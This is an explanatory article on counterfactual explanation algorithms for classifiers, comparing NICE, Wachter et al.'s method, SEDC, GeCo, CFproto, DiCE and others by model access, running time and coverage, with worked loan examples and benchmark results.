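# Access, running time and coverage: what counterfactual explanation algorithms need to work in deployed classifiers

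## What a counterfactual explanation is, and the three requirements

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for a classifier to reach another decision about them. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into classes, such as "approve" and "reject". For example, a 39-year-old woman with an income of $32,000 applies for a loan, and the bank's classifier rejects her. It would have approved her if her income had been $40,000 and everything else had stayed the same. The altered application (age 39, income $40,000) is the counterfactual, and the $8,000 difference is the explanation. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) uses this example to introduce an algorithm that finds such counterfactuals.

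The explanation gives the applicant one fact about how the classifier behaves near her own case, without describing its internal workings, which may involve millions of parameters. She can use that fact to understand the decision, contest it or plan her next application. The explanation holds only while the bank keeps the same classifier.

Suppose the bank approves an application when income in dollars plus 80 times age is at least 43,120. The applicant's total is 35,120, so she is 8,000 short. She would be approved with a raise of $8,000, with an income of $39,200 at age 49, or with her current income at age 140. All three are valid counterfactuals, meaning that they change the classifier's decision, so the bank needs some way to choose among them.

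The usual way is to ask for the nearest one. Write x for the original application, x′ for an altered one, f for the classifier and d for a measure of distance between applications. The problem is then:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ ∈ P

Here P is the set of permitted alterations. With more than two classes, a target class y′ replaces "any other class", and the first condition becomes f(x′) = y′. Any criterion for preferring one counterfactual to another must be built into d or P.

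### The first statement of the problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, put the task in this form in a paper on European data protection law. An older method by Martens and Provost already explained the classification of text documents by finding changes that would reverse it, but Wachter and colleagues turned the search into a single quantity to minimise. Their own loan example has an income of £30,000 and a threshold of £45,000, and they describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently. In symbols:

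min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this version f(x′) is a numerical score and y′ is the score the applicant would like to have. The first term penalizes missing that score, and the second keeps the counterfactual near the original. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. As λ grows, the penalty for any miss becomes very large, and in the limit only an x′ that hits the target will do. In practice the procedure solves for x′ at one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. In examples from a diabetes data set, the target risk was 0.5 and the counterfactuals scored 0.51. Since the search can get stuck in a poor local solution, the procedure runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

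For d they propose the sum of the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a value from the median:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Dividing by the MAD puts dollars and years on one scale. Suppose the MAD among the bank's customers is $10,000 for income and 10 years for age. The raise then has the smallest distance, 0.8. The combination of $39,200 and age 49 has a distance of 0.72 + 1 = 1.72, and waiting until age 140 has a distance of 10.1.

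The nearest counterfactual changes only income, not age, because the distance adds up absolute changes. Each further dollar or year adds as much distance as the one before, so with a linear rule like the bank's, the whole change goes to whichever feature closes the gap with the least distance. If the same distance uses squared changes instead, the first small step in any feature adds almost nothing, so the nearest counterfactual for this applicant combines a raise of about $7,949 with roughly eight more months of age, which is a worse explanation to give anyone.

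Wachter and colleagues encountered a more severe form of this problem. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answers contained fractional and negative values for race, a feature coded as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search moved the grade average instead, to −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the MAD-weighted sum, the grade average did not change for any of the five, and the exam score changed instead. For the two black students race changed as well, which showed that the network depended on it. The choice of d therefore matters a great deal, but no choice of d alone kept the answers sensible.

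### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Four properties come up throughout the literature. **Proximity** means that the total change, measured by d, is small. For example, a counterfactual that requires a raise of $8,000 is better than one that requires a raise of $10,000.

**Sparsity** means that few features change. The raise changes one feature, and the combination of income and age changes two. Sparsity is a crude measure of effort because, as Brughmans and colleagues point out, a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise are equally sparse. The argument for sparsity rests on psychological findings that people can handle about five to nine pieces of information at once. Few user studies have looked at counterfactuals, and some work on explanations in general has found users who prefer more complex ones.

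**Plausibility** means resemblance to real data, and the 140-year-old applicant fails it. It is less clear how much resemblance to require. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) identifies three standards in use. The weakest requires only that each value lie in the admissible range for its feature. That rules out an age of 140 but allows an applicant of 19 who earns $900,000, because each value is possible on its own. A stricter standard requires the combination of values to lie where data are dense, and another requires an actual or typical example from the data set. Plausibility also matters because a classifier's predictions are uncertain far from its training data, so a retrained classifier may well disagree with the old one there. The applicant could then get her $8,000 raise, return to the bank and be rejected again by the new model.

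**Actionability constraints** are rules on which features may change, in which direction and how far. Income can go up or down, age can only go up, and birthplace cannot change. A credit score is an in-between case, because the applicant cannot set it directly but may raise it through regular repayments. A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable. In the survey's example, a doctoral student from the Middle East cannot get a US visa for a conference, while similar students born elsewhere can. A counterfactual that changes the student's birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. Usage varies, and *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) counts the restriction to actionable features as part of plausibility.

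These properties conflict with each other. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) illustrates this with two paths across a decision boundary, a short one that leaves the region of real data and a longer one that stays inside it. Constraints can also rule out every counterfactual. If the loan applicant's income is fixed and the permitted ages stop at 100, none exists under the bank's rule.

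The formula simplifies by treating each feature as if it could change alone, but earning a new degree takes years, so the applicant also gets older. The survey therefore separates explanations, which describe the profile that would have been approved, from recommendations, which describe the actions that would produce that profile. Recommendations require a causal model of how the features influence one another. Few deployers have one, and much of the literature solves the simpler problem of finding explanations.

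### Why neural networks have useful gradients and tree ensembles do not

The formula defines what to look for but not how to find it. The method of Wachter and colleagues relies on gradients. A gradient lists, for each input feature, how fast the output rises or falls as that feature changes slightly. A neural network computes its score through a chain of weighted sums and simple functions. Nearly all of these have a slope at nearly every point, and calculus combines these slopes into a gradient for the whole network. Suppose a network scores the applicant 0.310 at $32,000 and 0.312 at $32,100. The difference shows that more income helps and by roughly how much. An optimiser takes a step in that direction, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. The method needs the score because a bare "approve" or "reject" has no slope, even when a neural network produces it.

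A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether income is at least $40,000, and gives the same output to everyone who ends up in the same leaf. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or gradient-boosted trees, combines many such trees. Suppose a bank uses three trees with thresholds at $36,000, $40,000 and $45,000, and approves an applicant when at least two of them approve. The score, which is the share of trees that approve, is 0 from $32,000 to $35,999, then jumps to one third at $36,000 and two thirds at $40,000. Adding trees makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but the score stays flat between them, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist.

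The penalty term in Wachter and colleagues' objective therefore contributes no slope, however large λ becomes, so the distance term alone moves x′, back towards the original application. One can estimate slopes numerically by shifting each feature a little and recomputing the score, but this requires extra calls to the classifier at every step, and a shift too small to cross a threshold still yields zero. Brughmans and colleagues call the numerical calculation a computational bottleneck. The problem matters in practice because tree ensembles are often among the most accurate classifiers for tabular data, which has one row per applicant and one column per feature.

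### Access, running time and coverage

A bank that wants to run one of these algorithms therefore has to consider both what the algorithm needs and how good its counterfactuals are. **Access** is whatever the method must have to work. The survey by Karimi and colleagues distinguishes four levels of access to the model: the predicted label alone, class probabilities, gradients, and all of the model's parameters. Access to the training data is separate, and a few methods also need control over how the model is trained. A model-agnostic method can explain any classifier by submitting inputs and reading outputs, but it may have other requirements. All the algorithms compared by Brughmans and colleagues ran without the model's internals but needed the training data and the model's scores.

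**Running time** is the time to produce one explanation. Some methods do a lot of work once per model to make each later explanation fast, so comparing methods requires both the preprocessing time and the time per explanation. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026), which tests such a method on random forests, reports the two separately. If two hours of preprocessing cut the time per explanation from one second to almost zero, the method saves time overall only after about 7,200 explanations.

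**Coverage** is the share of predictions for which the method returns a valid counterfactual. If 1,000 rejected applicants ask for an explanation and 620 get an altered application that the classifier would approve, coverage is 62%. Returning an altered application that the classifier still rejects counts as a failure, as does returning nothing.

A method can do well on two of these and be useless because of the third. The figures below are invented.

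| Method | Access needed | Time per explanation | Valid counterfactuals for 1,000 rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scores | 0.05 seconds | 620 |
| B | Scores | 4 minutes | 1,000 |
| C | All model parameters | 0.05 seconds | 1,000 |

Method A is fast and needs little access to the model, but leaves 380 people without an answer. Method B answers everyone, but takes almost 67 hours on one processor. Method C looks best, but it needs access to the model, and the bank buys its scores from another company and has never seen the model. There is a real tension between requiring little access, as A does, and avoiding delays like B's. Brughmans and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, an earlier version of the same work, observe that methods which minimise a loss function are efficient only on differentiable models, so making them model-agnostic makes them slower.

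### Where the three requirements come from

Both versions of *NICE* present the three requirements as their authors' own, identified from the needs of deployment. Later in the text, the 2022 version lists them as access, coverage and computation time and attributes them to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a credit that is only partly right.

Sokol and Flach propose a standard form on which the developers of any explanation method, counterfactual or otherwise, can record its properties. The form has 36 entries under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. Running time is covered by the entry on computational complexity, where developers give a theoretical bound or a measurement, such as the average time over 1,000 runs on stated hardware. Information about access is spread across entries. In the entry on applicable model class, developers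 state whether a method works with every model, one family of models or a single type. The entry titled "data and model transparency" mostly concerns whether the person who receives the explanation must be able to understand the features or the model. The entry on provenance relates more directly to access, since it covers whether an explanation draws on queries to the model, its internal parameters or a data set.

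No entry is named coverage, and none measures how often a method fails to return an explanation. The usability entries on completeness and context use the verb "cover", but they refer to how many other cases a single explanation also fits. This is a different quantity, because a method could give every applicant an explanation that fits nobody else, or give only one applicant in ten an explanation but have it fit hundreds of others. The form may omit coverage because its worked example is LIME, which fits a small linear model around the prediction being explained and practically always returns something, whereas a search for a counterfactual can find nothing.

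Researchers on counterfactuals were already using "coverage" in this sense. Karimi and colleagues, whose method finds counterfactuals with a logic solver, advertised "100% coverage" in 2020, meaning a counterfactual for any sample. The survey from later that year lists coverage with optimality, running time and access as properties that methods trade against each other. Its definition is more lenient than that of Brughmans and colleagues, because a method has to find a plausible counterfactual only where at least one exists. The applicant with a fixed income and an age limit of 100 therefore counts against the algorithm only under the stricter definition.

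## The case for model queries only and a guaranteed answer

Brughmans and colleagues use the stricter definition because they consider an explainer that sometimes returns nothing unusable in many deployments. They mainly object that most methods fail unpredictably. A bank cannot promise rejected applicants an explanation if it does not know which of them the algorithm will fail on. They cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as an example of a law that requires explanations.

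A model-agnostic explainer can stay in use when a bank replaces its classifier. If a lender switches from a neural network to gradient-boosted trees, an explainer that relies on the network's gradients has to be replaced too. *GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) adds that a deployer may have no choice but to use queries alone, because intellectual property rules can hide the model or its owner may offer it only through a web interface. It therefore defines "black-box" strictly, to mean that the explainer can get the classifier's output on any input and nothing else. Several methods described as black-box don't meet this definition, including the logic-solver method of Karimi and colleagues, whose paper has "model-agnostic" in its title but which translates the classifier's code into a formula.

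NICE meets this standard because it uses only the model's scores, but it also needs the training data. Brughmans's dissertation, *Counterfactual explanations for real-world applications* (2023), studies how to implement NICE in the risk management system of the Belgian Customs Agency. It identifies four stakeholder groups (data scientists, targeting officers, domain experts and the people subject to the decisions) and examines what form of explanation each needs.

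### How NICE searches

NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) finds an existing record that the classifier puts in the other class, then sets the applicant's features to that record's values, one at a time, until the decision changes.

The record it starts from is the nearest unlike neighbour, z. This is the closest training example that the classifier puts in the other class and whose true label is also that class. The distance from x to z is a sum over features:

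d(x, z) = Σₖ dₖ(xₖ, zₖ)

For a numerical feature, dₖ is |xₖ − zₖ| divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, dₖ is 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ. Each dₖ is therefore between 0 and 1, and the difference between renting and owning a home counts as much as the difference between the lowest and highest customer incomes.

NICE lists the features on which x and z differ. For each one, it makes a hybrid, a copy of x with that feature's value taken from z. It computes a reward for every hybrid, keeps the one with the highest reward and checks its class. If the class has changed, NICE returns the hybrid. Otherwise it starts another round from that hybrid with the remaining features.

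The reward depends on which property the deployer wants. Let the score f run from −1 to 1, with negative scores meaning rejection, and let ŷ be the predicted class of x (−1 for a rejected applicant). Write c for the hybrid kept so far and c′ for a candidate with one more copied feature. The three rewards are:

Sparsity: R = ŷ · (f(c) − f(c′))

Proximity: R = ŷ · (f(c) − f(c′)) / (d(x, c′) − d(x, c))

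Plausibility: R = ŷ · (f(c) − f(c′)) · (E(c) − E(c′))

The sparsity reward is how far the score moves towards the other class. Each round changes exactly one feature, so moving the score as far as possible each round tends to change the fewest features. The proximity reward is the score's movement towards the other class per unit of distance. In the plausibility reward, E is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on the bank's data rebuilds typical records more accurately than odd ones, so a drop in E suggests that the hybrid has become more realistic.

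The plausibility reward is flawed because it multiplies two quantities that can both be negative, so a candidate that moves the score the wrong way and also looks less realistic gets a positive reward. Brughmans and colleagues call the three versions NICE(spars), NICE(prox) and NICE(plaus). A fourth, NICE(none), skips the search and returns z.

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier that also uses savings and housing gives the 39-year-old applicant from earlier a score of −0.30. Across the bank's customers, income spans $100,000, savings span $50,000 and age spans 50 years. For simplicity, we assume that the gains in score add up.

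| Feature | Applicant | Nearest unlike neighbour | Distance | Gain in score if copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $32,000 | $42,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Savings | $2,000 | $12,000 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Age | 39 | 44 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Housing | Rents | Owns | 1.00 | 0.25 |

NICE(spars) tries all four features and keeps housing, which has the largest gain. The score rises to −0.05, which is still a rejection. It then tries the other three and keeps income, which raises the score to 0.15. The explanation is that the bank would have approved her if she had owned her home and earned $10,000 more.

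NICE(prox) divides each feature's gain by its distance. The result is 2 for income, 0.75 for savings, 0.25 for housing and 0.2 for age, so it copies income first and savings second, which brings the score to 0.05. This explanation also changes two features, but its total distance is 0.30 instead of 1.10, and few people would find it harder to act on than buying a home.

Each search scored seven hybrids. If z differs from x in d features, the search scores d hybrids in the first round, d − 1 in the next, and so on, for at most d(d + 1)/2 in total. That is at most 10 hybrids for four features and 55 for ten. Trying every combination of ten features would mean scoring 1,023.

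The saving has a drawback, because NICE never takes back a copied feature. When gains add up, as they do here, NICE(spars) still finds the smallest possible number of features for its neighbour, since it takes the largest gains first. When features interact, it can miss a shorter answer. Suppose savings and age do nothing separately but together are enough for approval. Copying just one of them in the first round gains nothing, so NICE may copy housing and income before either of them.

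NICE also copies whole values from the neighbour. If the score rises evenly with income, the applicant in the example needs a raise of just over $7,500 alongside the extra savings, but NICE(prox) reports a raise of $10,000 because that matches the neighbour's income. NICE does not prove that its counterfactual is optimal, and closer ones will often exist. However, copying whole values suits tree ensembles, because changing the applicant's income to that of an approved customer has a good chance of crossing a threshold.

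The four versions can give quite similar answers on real data. Brughmans and colleagues give an example from a census data set used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The person is 52, works 60 hours a week, has no capital gains and is classified as below that threshold. The nearest unlike neighbour is 54, works 50 hours and has capital gains of $5,178. NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) both copy only the capital gains. NICE(plaus) also copies the age, probably because people in the data with capital gains of that size tend to be older.

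### How the cost grows

With k training records and m features, finding the neighbour takes on the order of k·m steps. In the worst case x and z differ in every feature, so the search scores on the order of m² hybrids. If F is the cost of one call to the classifier and G the cost of one call to the autoencoder, the worst cases are:

NICE(spars): O(F·m² + k·m)

NICE(prox): O(m³ + F·m² + k·m)

NICE(plaus): O((F + G)·m² + k·m)

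The m³ comes from recomputing the distance over all m features for every hybrid. Each hybrid differs from the previous one in a single feature, so the distance changes only by the distance in that feature, and a program could update the total instead of recomputing it.

The calls to the classifier matter more in practice. On the census data set, which has 14 features and about 39,000 training records, NICE(spars) took 29 milliseconds per explanation for a neural network but 1.1 seconds for a random forest, which takes longer to produce each prediction. The slowest result was an average of 17.4 seconds, for NICE(plaus) with the random forest on a data set with 168 features.

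The scan for the neighbour could become too slow at a large lender. NICE(none), which does little besides the scan, took 22 milliseconds on the census data with the neural network. At the same rate, ten million records would take about 5.6 seconds. The lender could index the records or search only a sample, which would keep the guarantee as long as the sample contains a suitable record.

### Why the search always ends in a valid answer

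NICE always succeeds, and the proof is short. Let z be the nearest unlike neighbour, and suppose that it differs from x in d features. Every round copies one more of these features from z and undoes none. If a hybrid changes class before round d, NICE returns it, and it is valid. Otherwise, the search reaches round d, when the hybrid has all of z's values and so is z itself. This answer is also valid, because NICE chose z to be an instance that the classifier puts in the other class.

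NICE therefore has a valid answer as soon as it finds the neighbour z. A system with a strict time limit can then stop the search at any point and return z.

The proof does not depend on the reward. NICE would reach a valid answer even if it copied features in alphabetical order, so a deployer who sees only "approve" or "reject" can keep the full coverage. The scores help NICE choose which features to copy first. Without them, it cannot rank the hybrids that leave the decision unchanged, and its explanations will tend to change more features than they need to.

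The proof holds only if a suitable z exists. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software package with its own version of NICE, states the condition as the existence of a correctly classified observation with the desired prediction. If a fraud detector flagged none of its training transactions, NICE would have nothing to start from. The proof doesn't need z's true label to match the desired prediction, because validity depends only on the classifier's decision on z. NICE requires the match because the classifier's predictions are more trustworthy near examples it classified correctly, which may also help an explanation remain valid after retraining. If the only observations with the desired prediction are misclassified, dropping this requirement restores the guarantee.

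The classifier's prediction for z must also be the same at the end of the search as when NICE selected z. This can fail if NICE selects z using stored predictions from before a model update.

In a credit setting, the condition most likely to fail is that every differing feature must be free to change. Under the bank's earlier rule, income plus 80 times age had to reach 43,120. Suppose the applicant's nearest unlike neighbour is 64 and earns $38,500, for a total of 43,620. If the bank forbids changes to age, NICE can copy only the income. At age 39, that income gives the applicant a total of 41,620, so the bank still rejects her. NICE has no more features to copy and returns no valid counterfactual, even though an income of $40,000 at age 39 would meet the threshold.

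A natural fix is to apply the constraints when choosing z. If age cannot change, NICE considers only approved customers aged 39. If age can only rise, it considers those aged 39 or over. The proof then holds again, because every value in a hybrid comes from either x or z, and both are within the limits. Dandl and colleagues list such bounds as a possible extension to their package. A 2024 master's thesis, *IBACE An Algorithm for Instance Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations*, starts from the limitations of NICE and builds actionability into the method.

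However, the repair makes the first condition harder to meet. Suppose a bank has 560 approved customers on file and freezes four features, each with five equally common and independent values. On average, only one customer in 625 will match a given applicant on all four, so many applicants will have no match. Schleich and colleagues report that a database may contain no record that is both classified favourably and permitted for a particular person. The guarantee therefore covers all unconstrained explanations, but it covers constrained ones only when such a record exists.

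Rules that connect features cause another difficulty. Suppose a higher degree must come with at least four more years of age. The neighbour may satisfy this rule while a hybrid that copies its degree but not its age breaks it. NICE would have to keep copying features until the hybrid both changes class and obeys the rule. It would still finish at z in the worst case, but more of the answers would be unmodified neighbours.

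### Other methods that only query the model

**The What-If Tool**, which Wexler and colleagues built at Google, returns the nearest record in the other class unchanged. It is almost the same as NICE(none), but it measures distance differently and does not check that the record's true label matches the prediction. As Dandl and colleagues describe it, the method needs only a predicted class label from the model, which is less than NICE needs. Its coverage is complete for the same reason. Schleich and colleagues consider its explanations poor because it can return only people already in the data, who usually differ from the applicant in many ways. Returning a real customer's record also raises a privacy problem.

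Martens and Provost first designed **SEDC** for text documents. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) extend it to data of any type. They define an explanation as a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision, but changing any smaller subset does not. On tabular data, SEDC works much like NICE(spars) and has the same implicit reward, but it replaces values with each feature's mean or most common value instead of copying them from a neighbour.

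The search therefore ends at an artificial "average customer", the same one for everybody. If the classifier approves this customer, SEDC finds an answer for every rejected applicant, by the same argument as for NICE, but it may find none for an approved applicant who wants to know what would have led to rejection. With two classes, SEDC is guaranteed to succeed in only one direction. This should matter little in fraud detection, where investigators ask about alarms. The average transaction is presumably legitimate, so SEDC should be able to explain every alarm. The deployer can check in advance which direction is guaranteed by submitting the average record to the classifier once.

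**Growing Spheres**, which Laugel, Lesot and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs the least access of these methods because it uses only predicted labels and no training data. It samples random points in a ball around x and shrinks the ball until no sampled point belongs to the other class. Then it samples larger and larger shells around the ball until it finds a point in the other class. Finally, it resets that point's features to their original values, smallest changes first, as long as the point stays in the other class.

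Without data, Growing Spheres has no known valid answer to return if its search fails. If the approved region fills one ten-thousandth of a shell, 1,000 random points will all miss it about 90% of the time. If that region is also small and enclosed, later shells may lie entirely beyond it. The method also cannot distinguish realistic customers from impossible ones, and drawing random points from a ball makes little sense for categorical features such as housing.

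Schleich and colleagues argue that explanations are of little use unless they respect the rules of the domain, so GeCo lets an analyst write those rules. A rule can require that gender stay the same, or that a higher level of education come with more than four extra years of age. The analyst can also group features such as education and income, so that GeCo uses only combinations of their values that occur in the data.

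GeCo then runs a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, alters and combines them, and discards the worst. It starts from the applicant alone and creates 20 candidates for each group of features, each changing only that group. Every later round changes one more group in existing candidates and merges pairs that changed different groups. GeCo ranks the candidates that the classifier approves by their distance from the applicant, and gives those it rejects a penalty that puts them behind all the approved ones. It keeps the 100 best for the next round. The search ends when the classifier approves all of the top five and the latest round has added no new candidates to them.

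This design handles constraints better than NICE, because every candidate obeys the rules. But nothing guarantees that the search will find five valid candidates, and NICE's argument doesn't apply because GeCo has no valid end point to move towards. GeCo also makes thousands of calls to the classifier. Its designers speed these up by simplifying the classifier's code for each set of changed features, which together with more compact storage makes the whole search up to 5.2 times as fast. They acknowledge that GeCo no longer explains a black box when it simplifies the code.

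Sampling methods can miss the target even in ordinary use. Dandl and colleagues demonstrate another genetic algorithm, MOC, on German credit data. MOC treats reaching the target prediction as one goal to balance against proximity, sparsity and plausibility. For a customer with a 38% predicted chance of being a good risk, they asked for changes that would raise it to at least 60%. MOC returned 53 candidates, of which 22 met the target, so someone has to filter out the other 31 before the customer gets an answer.

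### The experiment on 40 data sets

Brughmans and colleagues (*Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, 2024) compared the four versions of NICE with six other methods. They chose 40 data sets from a public collection, each with two classes and at least 500 records. They trained a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer on each data set, then used all ten methods to explain both models' predictions for the same 200 test inputs. The resulting 160,000 attempts each ran on a single processor of the same type.

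| Method | Coverage, neural network | Coverage, random forest | Average time, neural network | Average time, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE(none) | 100% | 100% | 3.7 ms | 62 ms |
| NICE(spars) | 100% | 100% | 14.8 ms | 573 ms |
| NICE(prox) | 100% | 100% | 20 ms | 926 ms |
| NICE(plaus) | 100% | 100% | 81 ms | 2.1 s |
| What-If Tool | 100% | 100% | 6.1 ms | 95 ms |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 72.0% | 46 ms | 1.5 s |
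| CFproto | 76.7% | 68.2% | 19 s | 13 min |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 63.3% | 131 s | 34 min |
| CBR | 62.7% | 48.3% | 26 ms | 321 ms |
| GeCo | 49.4% | 39.4% | 1.6 s | 6.5 s |

CBR adapts pairs of similar past cases with different outcomes, and CFproto steers its search towards a typical member of the other class. CFproto and DiCE can both use a model's gradients, but their times here were measured without gradient access to put all ten methods on equal terms.

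The coverage figures for GeCo are uncertain. The table above uses the figures from the tables in the 2022 version of the work, but the text of that version gives 32.4% for the neural network and 35.5% for the random forest. GeCo has the lowest coverage with either pair of figures.

NICE's 100% coverage follows from its design, so the informative results are the running times and the failure rates of the other methods. Those failures also affect the comparison of quality, because the experiment ranked all ten methods on every input and gave the worst rank to any method that returned nothing. On the neural network, SEDC had an average sparsity rank of 3.16, against 1.42 for NICE(spars), where 1 is best. But SEDC failed on 21.6% of inputs. Five methods always answered, so each of these failures must have ranked between sixth and tenth. This means SEDC's average rank on the inputs it did explain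 was between about 1.3 and 2.4, and its failures account for much of its worse overall rank.

By contrast, NICE(none) and the What-If Tool had the best plausibility ranks on the neural network, because they return real records. NICE(plaus) combines two real records, and the result may not resemble any other real one. It was close behind on the autoencoder's measure, which it optimises, but did significantly worse than NICE(none) on all the other plausibility measures in the experiment.

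The results support the claim that a deployer can have full coverage in little time. They are weaker evidence for NICE's search, since any method in the table could have reached 100% by returning the nearest unlike neighbour whenever its own search failed. That lookup takes 3.7 milliseconds on average with the neural network, and the deployer already holds the training data that all ten methods need. People who received the fallback would get a valid explanation with more changes in it, and the bank could identify them from the failed searches.

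## The case for using the model's gradients

That fallback can only return the record of an existing customer, who may differ greatly from the applicant. A bank that runs its own neural network can use the network's gradient to search for a closer counterfactual. The gradient shows which changes to the application would raise the score fastest, even if no past customer has the resulting combination of values. On this view, a bank that has the gradient gains nothing by treating its own model as a black box.

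Getting the gradient also takes only a few times as much computation as making one prediction, however many features there are. Deep-learning software runs the network forwards to get the score, then works backwards through the layers to get the slope for every feature at once.

### The cost of doing without gradients

Software that can only submit inputs and read scores has to estimate each slope separately. The usual method, central differences, shifts one feature up and down by a small amount ε and compares the scores:

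∂f/∂xₖ ≈ (f(x + εₖ) − f(x − εₖ)) / 2ε

Here εₖ changes feature k by ε and leaves the others unchanged. With m features, each step of the search needs 2m calls to the classifier. An application with 20 numerical features needs 40 calls per step, or 200,000 for a search of 5,000 steps.

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, timed searches on images of handwritten digits, using either estimated gradients or the network's own. Estimation needs two model calls per pixel, or 1,568 calls per step for these 784-pixel images, and 100 steps took 54.6 seconds on a laptop. With the network's own gradients, an average search took 13.1 seconds for 5,158 steps, or about 2.5 milliseconds per step. Estimation made each step more than 200 times slower, and at that rate a search of average length would have taken about 47 minutes.

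Their method, CFproto, avoids most of these calls by giving the search a destination. The destination is a prototype p, which represents the other class. It can be an average of nearby records in compressed form or, for tabular data, a single nearby record. For a change δ to the application x, the tabular version minimises:

c · (prediction penalty) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + θ‖x + δ − p‖₂²

The two middle terms keep the change small, and the last one pulls the application towards the prototype. Since the prototype is in the other class, the search can drop the prediction penalty and call the classifier just once per step to check whether the class has changed. Without the penalty, a hundred steps on the digits took 0.53 seconds.

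Without the prediction penalty and the small β term, the lowest point of the loss lies θ/(1 + θ) of the way from the input x to the prototype p, which is 99% at θ = 100. The search therefore moves almost all the way to the prototype and keeps the closest valid point it passes. Adding the prototype speeds up the search even when gradients are available. On medical data with 30 features, it cut the average search time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds, and dropping the prediction penalty as well cut it to 0.22. These averages cover only searches that found a counterfactual, and Brughmans and colleagues list CFproto among the methods that do not guarantee one for every input.

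### Why minimising a penalty can miss the target

The penalty method of Wachter and colleagues, which penalises missing the target score with a rising weight λ, shows how a gradient search can fail. At each value of λ, they use Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, to adjust the application itself. They report that any optimiser able to train the classifier works about equally well.

Take the applicant whose score rose from 0.310 to 0.312 with an extra $100 of income. Suppose that the score keeps rising at this rate and that approval requires 0.5, so she needs a raise of $9,500. One unit of distance is $10,000 of income, which adds 0.2 to the score. If the search raises her income by t units, the loss is:

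λ(0.19 − 0.2t)² + t

Setting the derivative to zero gives a remaining shortfall of 0.19 − 0.2t = 2.5/λ. At λ = 100, the raise that minimizes the loss is $8,250, which takes her score to 0.475. At λ = 1,000 it is $9,375, for a score of 0.4975. At λ = 10 the loss is lowest with no raise. The shortfall shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so the bank would reject her at all of these incomes.

Setting the target above the threshold solves this problem. With a target of 0.55 and λ = 100, the search stops at a score of 0.525. The result is valid, but its raise of $10,750 is $1,250 more than she needs.

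A higher target doesn't help if the search gets stuck. A network's score can rise with income, peak at 0.45 and fall before rising past 0.5. The slope at the peak is zero, so the penalty doesn't move the search away from it, whatever the value of λ. Restarting from other random points makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Categorical features are also difficult for a gradient search. If renting is coded as 0 and owning as 1, the search may settle on 0.6, and rounding that to 1 can change the decision back to the original one. Wachter and colleagues handled race in their law school example by running one search with the value fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1, then keeping the nearer result. This works for a single feature, but ten binary features would require 1,024 searches.

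### Several counterfactuals at once

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) extends the penalty approach to a set of k counterfactuals, so that an applicant who cannot act on one might be able to act on another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, define its loss for counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ as:

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

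The first term penalizes counterfactuals that miss the desired class y, and the second penalizes distance from the applicant. The third rewards diversity, measured by det(K), the determinant of a similarity matrix K whose entry for cᵢ and cⱼ is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². It is 0 when they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. Most of the reward therefore comes from making the counterfactuals somewhat different, and moving them further apart adds little.

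For yloss, DiCE uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), where z is the network's raw output before conversion to a probability. The penalty disappears once z reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73. Aiming beyond 0.5 makes a valid result more likely but moves the counterfactual somewhat farther from the original input.

DiCE starts from random points and takes at most 5,000 gradient steps. It then picks the highest-valued option for each categorical feature and undoes small changes to numerical features where doing so doesn't change the decision. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that the search may still end without a valid counterfactual, because the loss can have several low points. In their tests on networks with one hidden layer, nearly all the counterfactuals were valid on all four data sets, with up to ten generated per person.

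DiCE's developers used the same weights for everyone, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, because they thought it was a problem to give people explanations produced under different settings. Fixed weights do not always work. The experiments in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) start the weight on distance at 10 and divide it by ten until DiCE finds enough counterfactuals.

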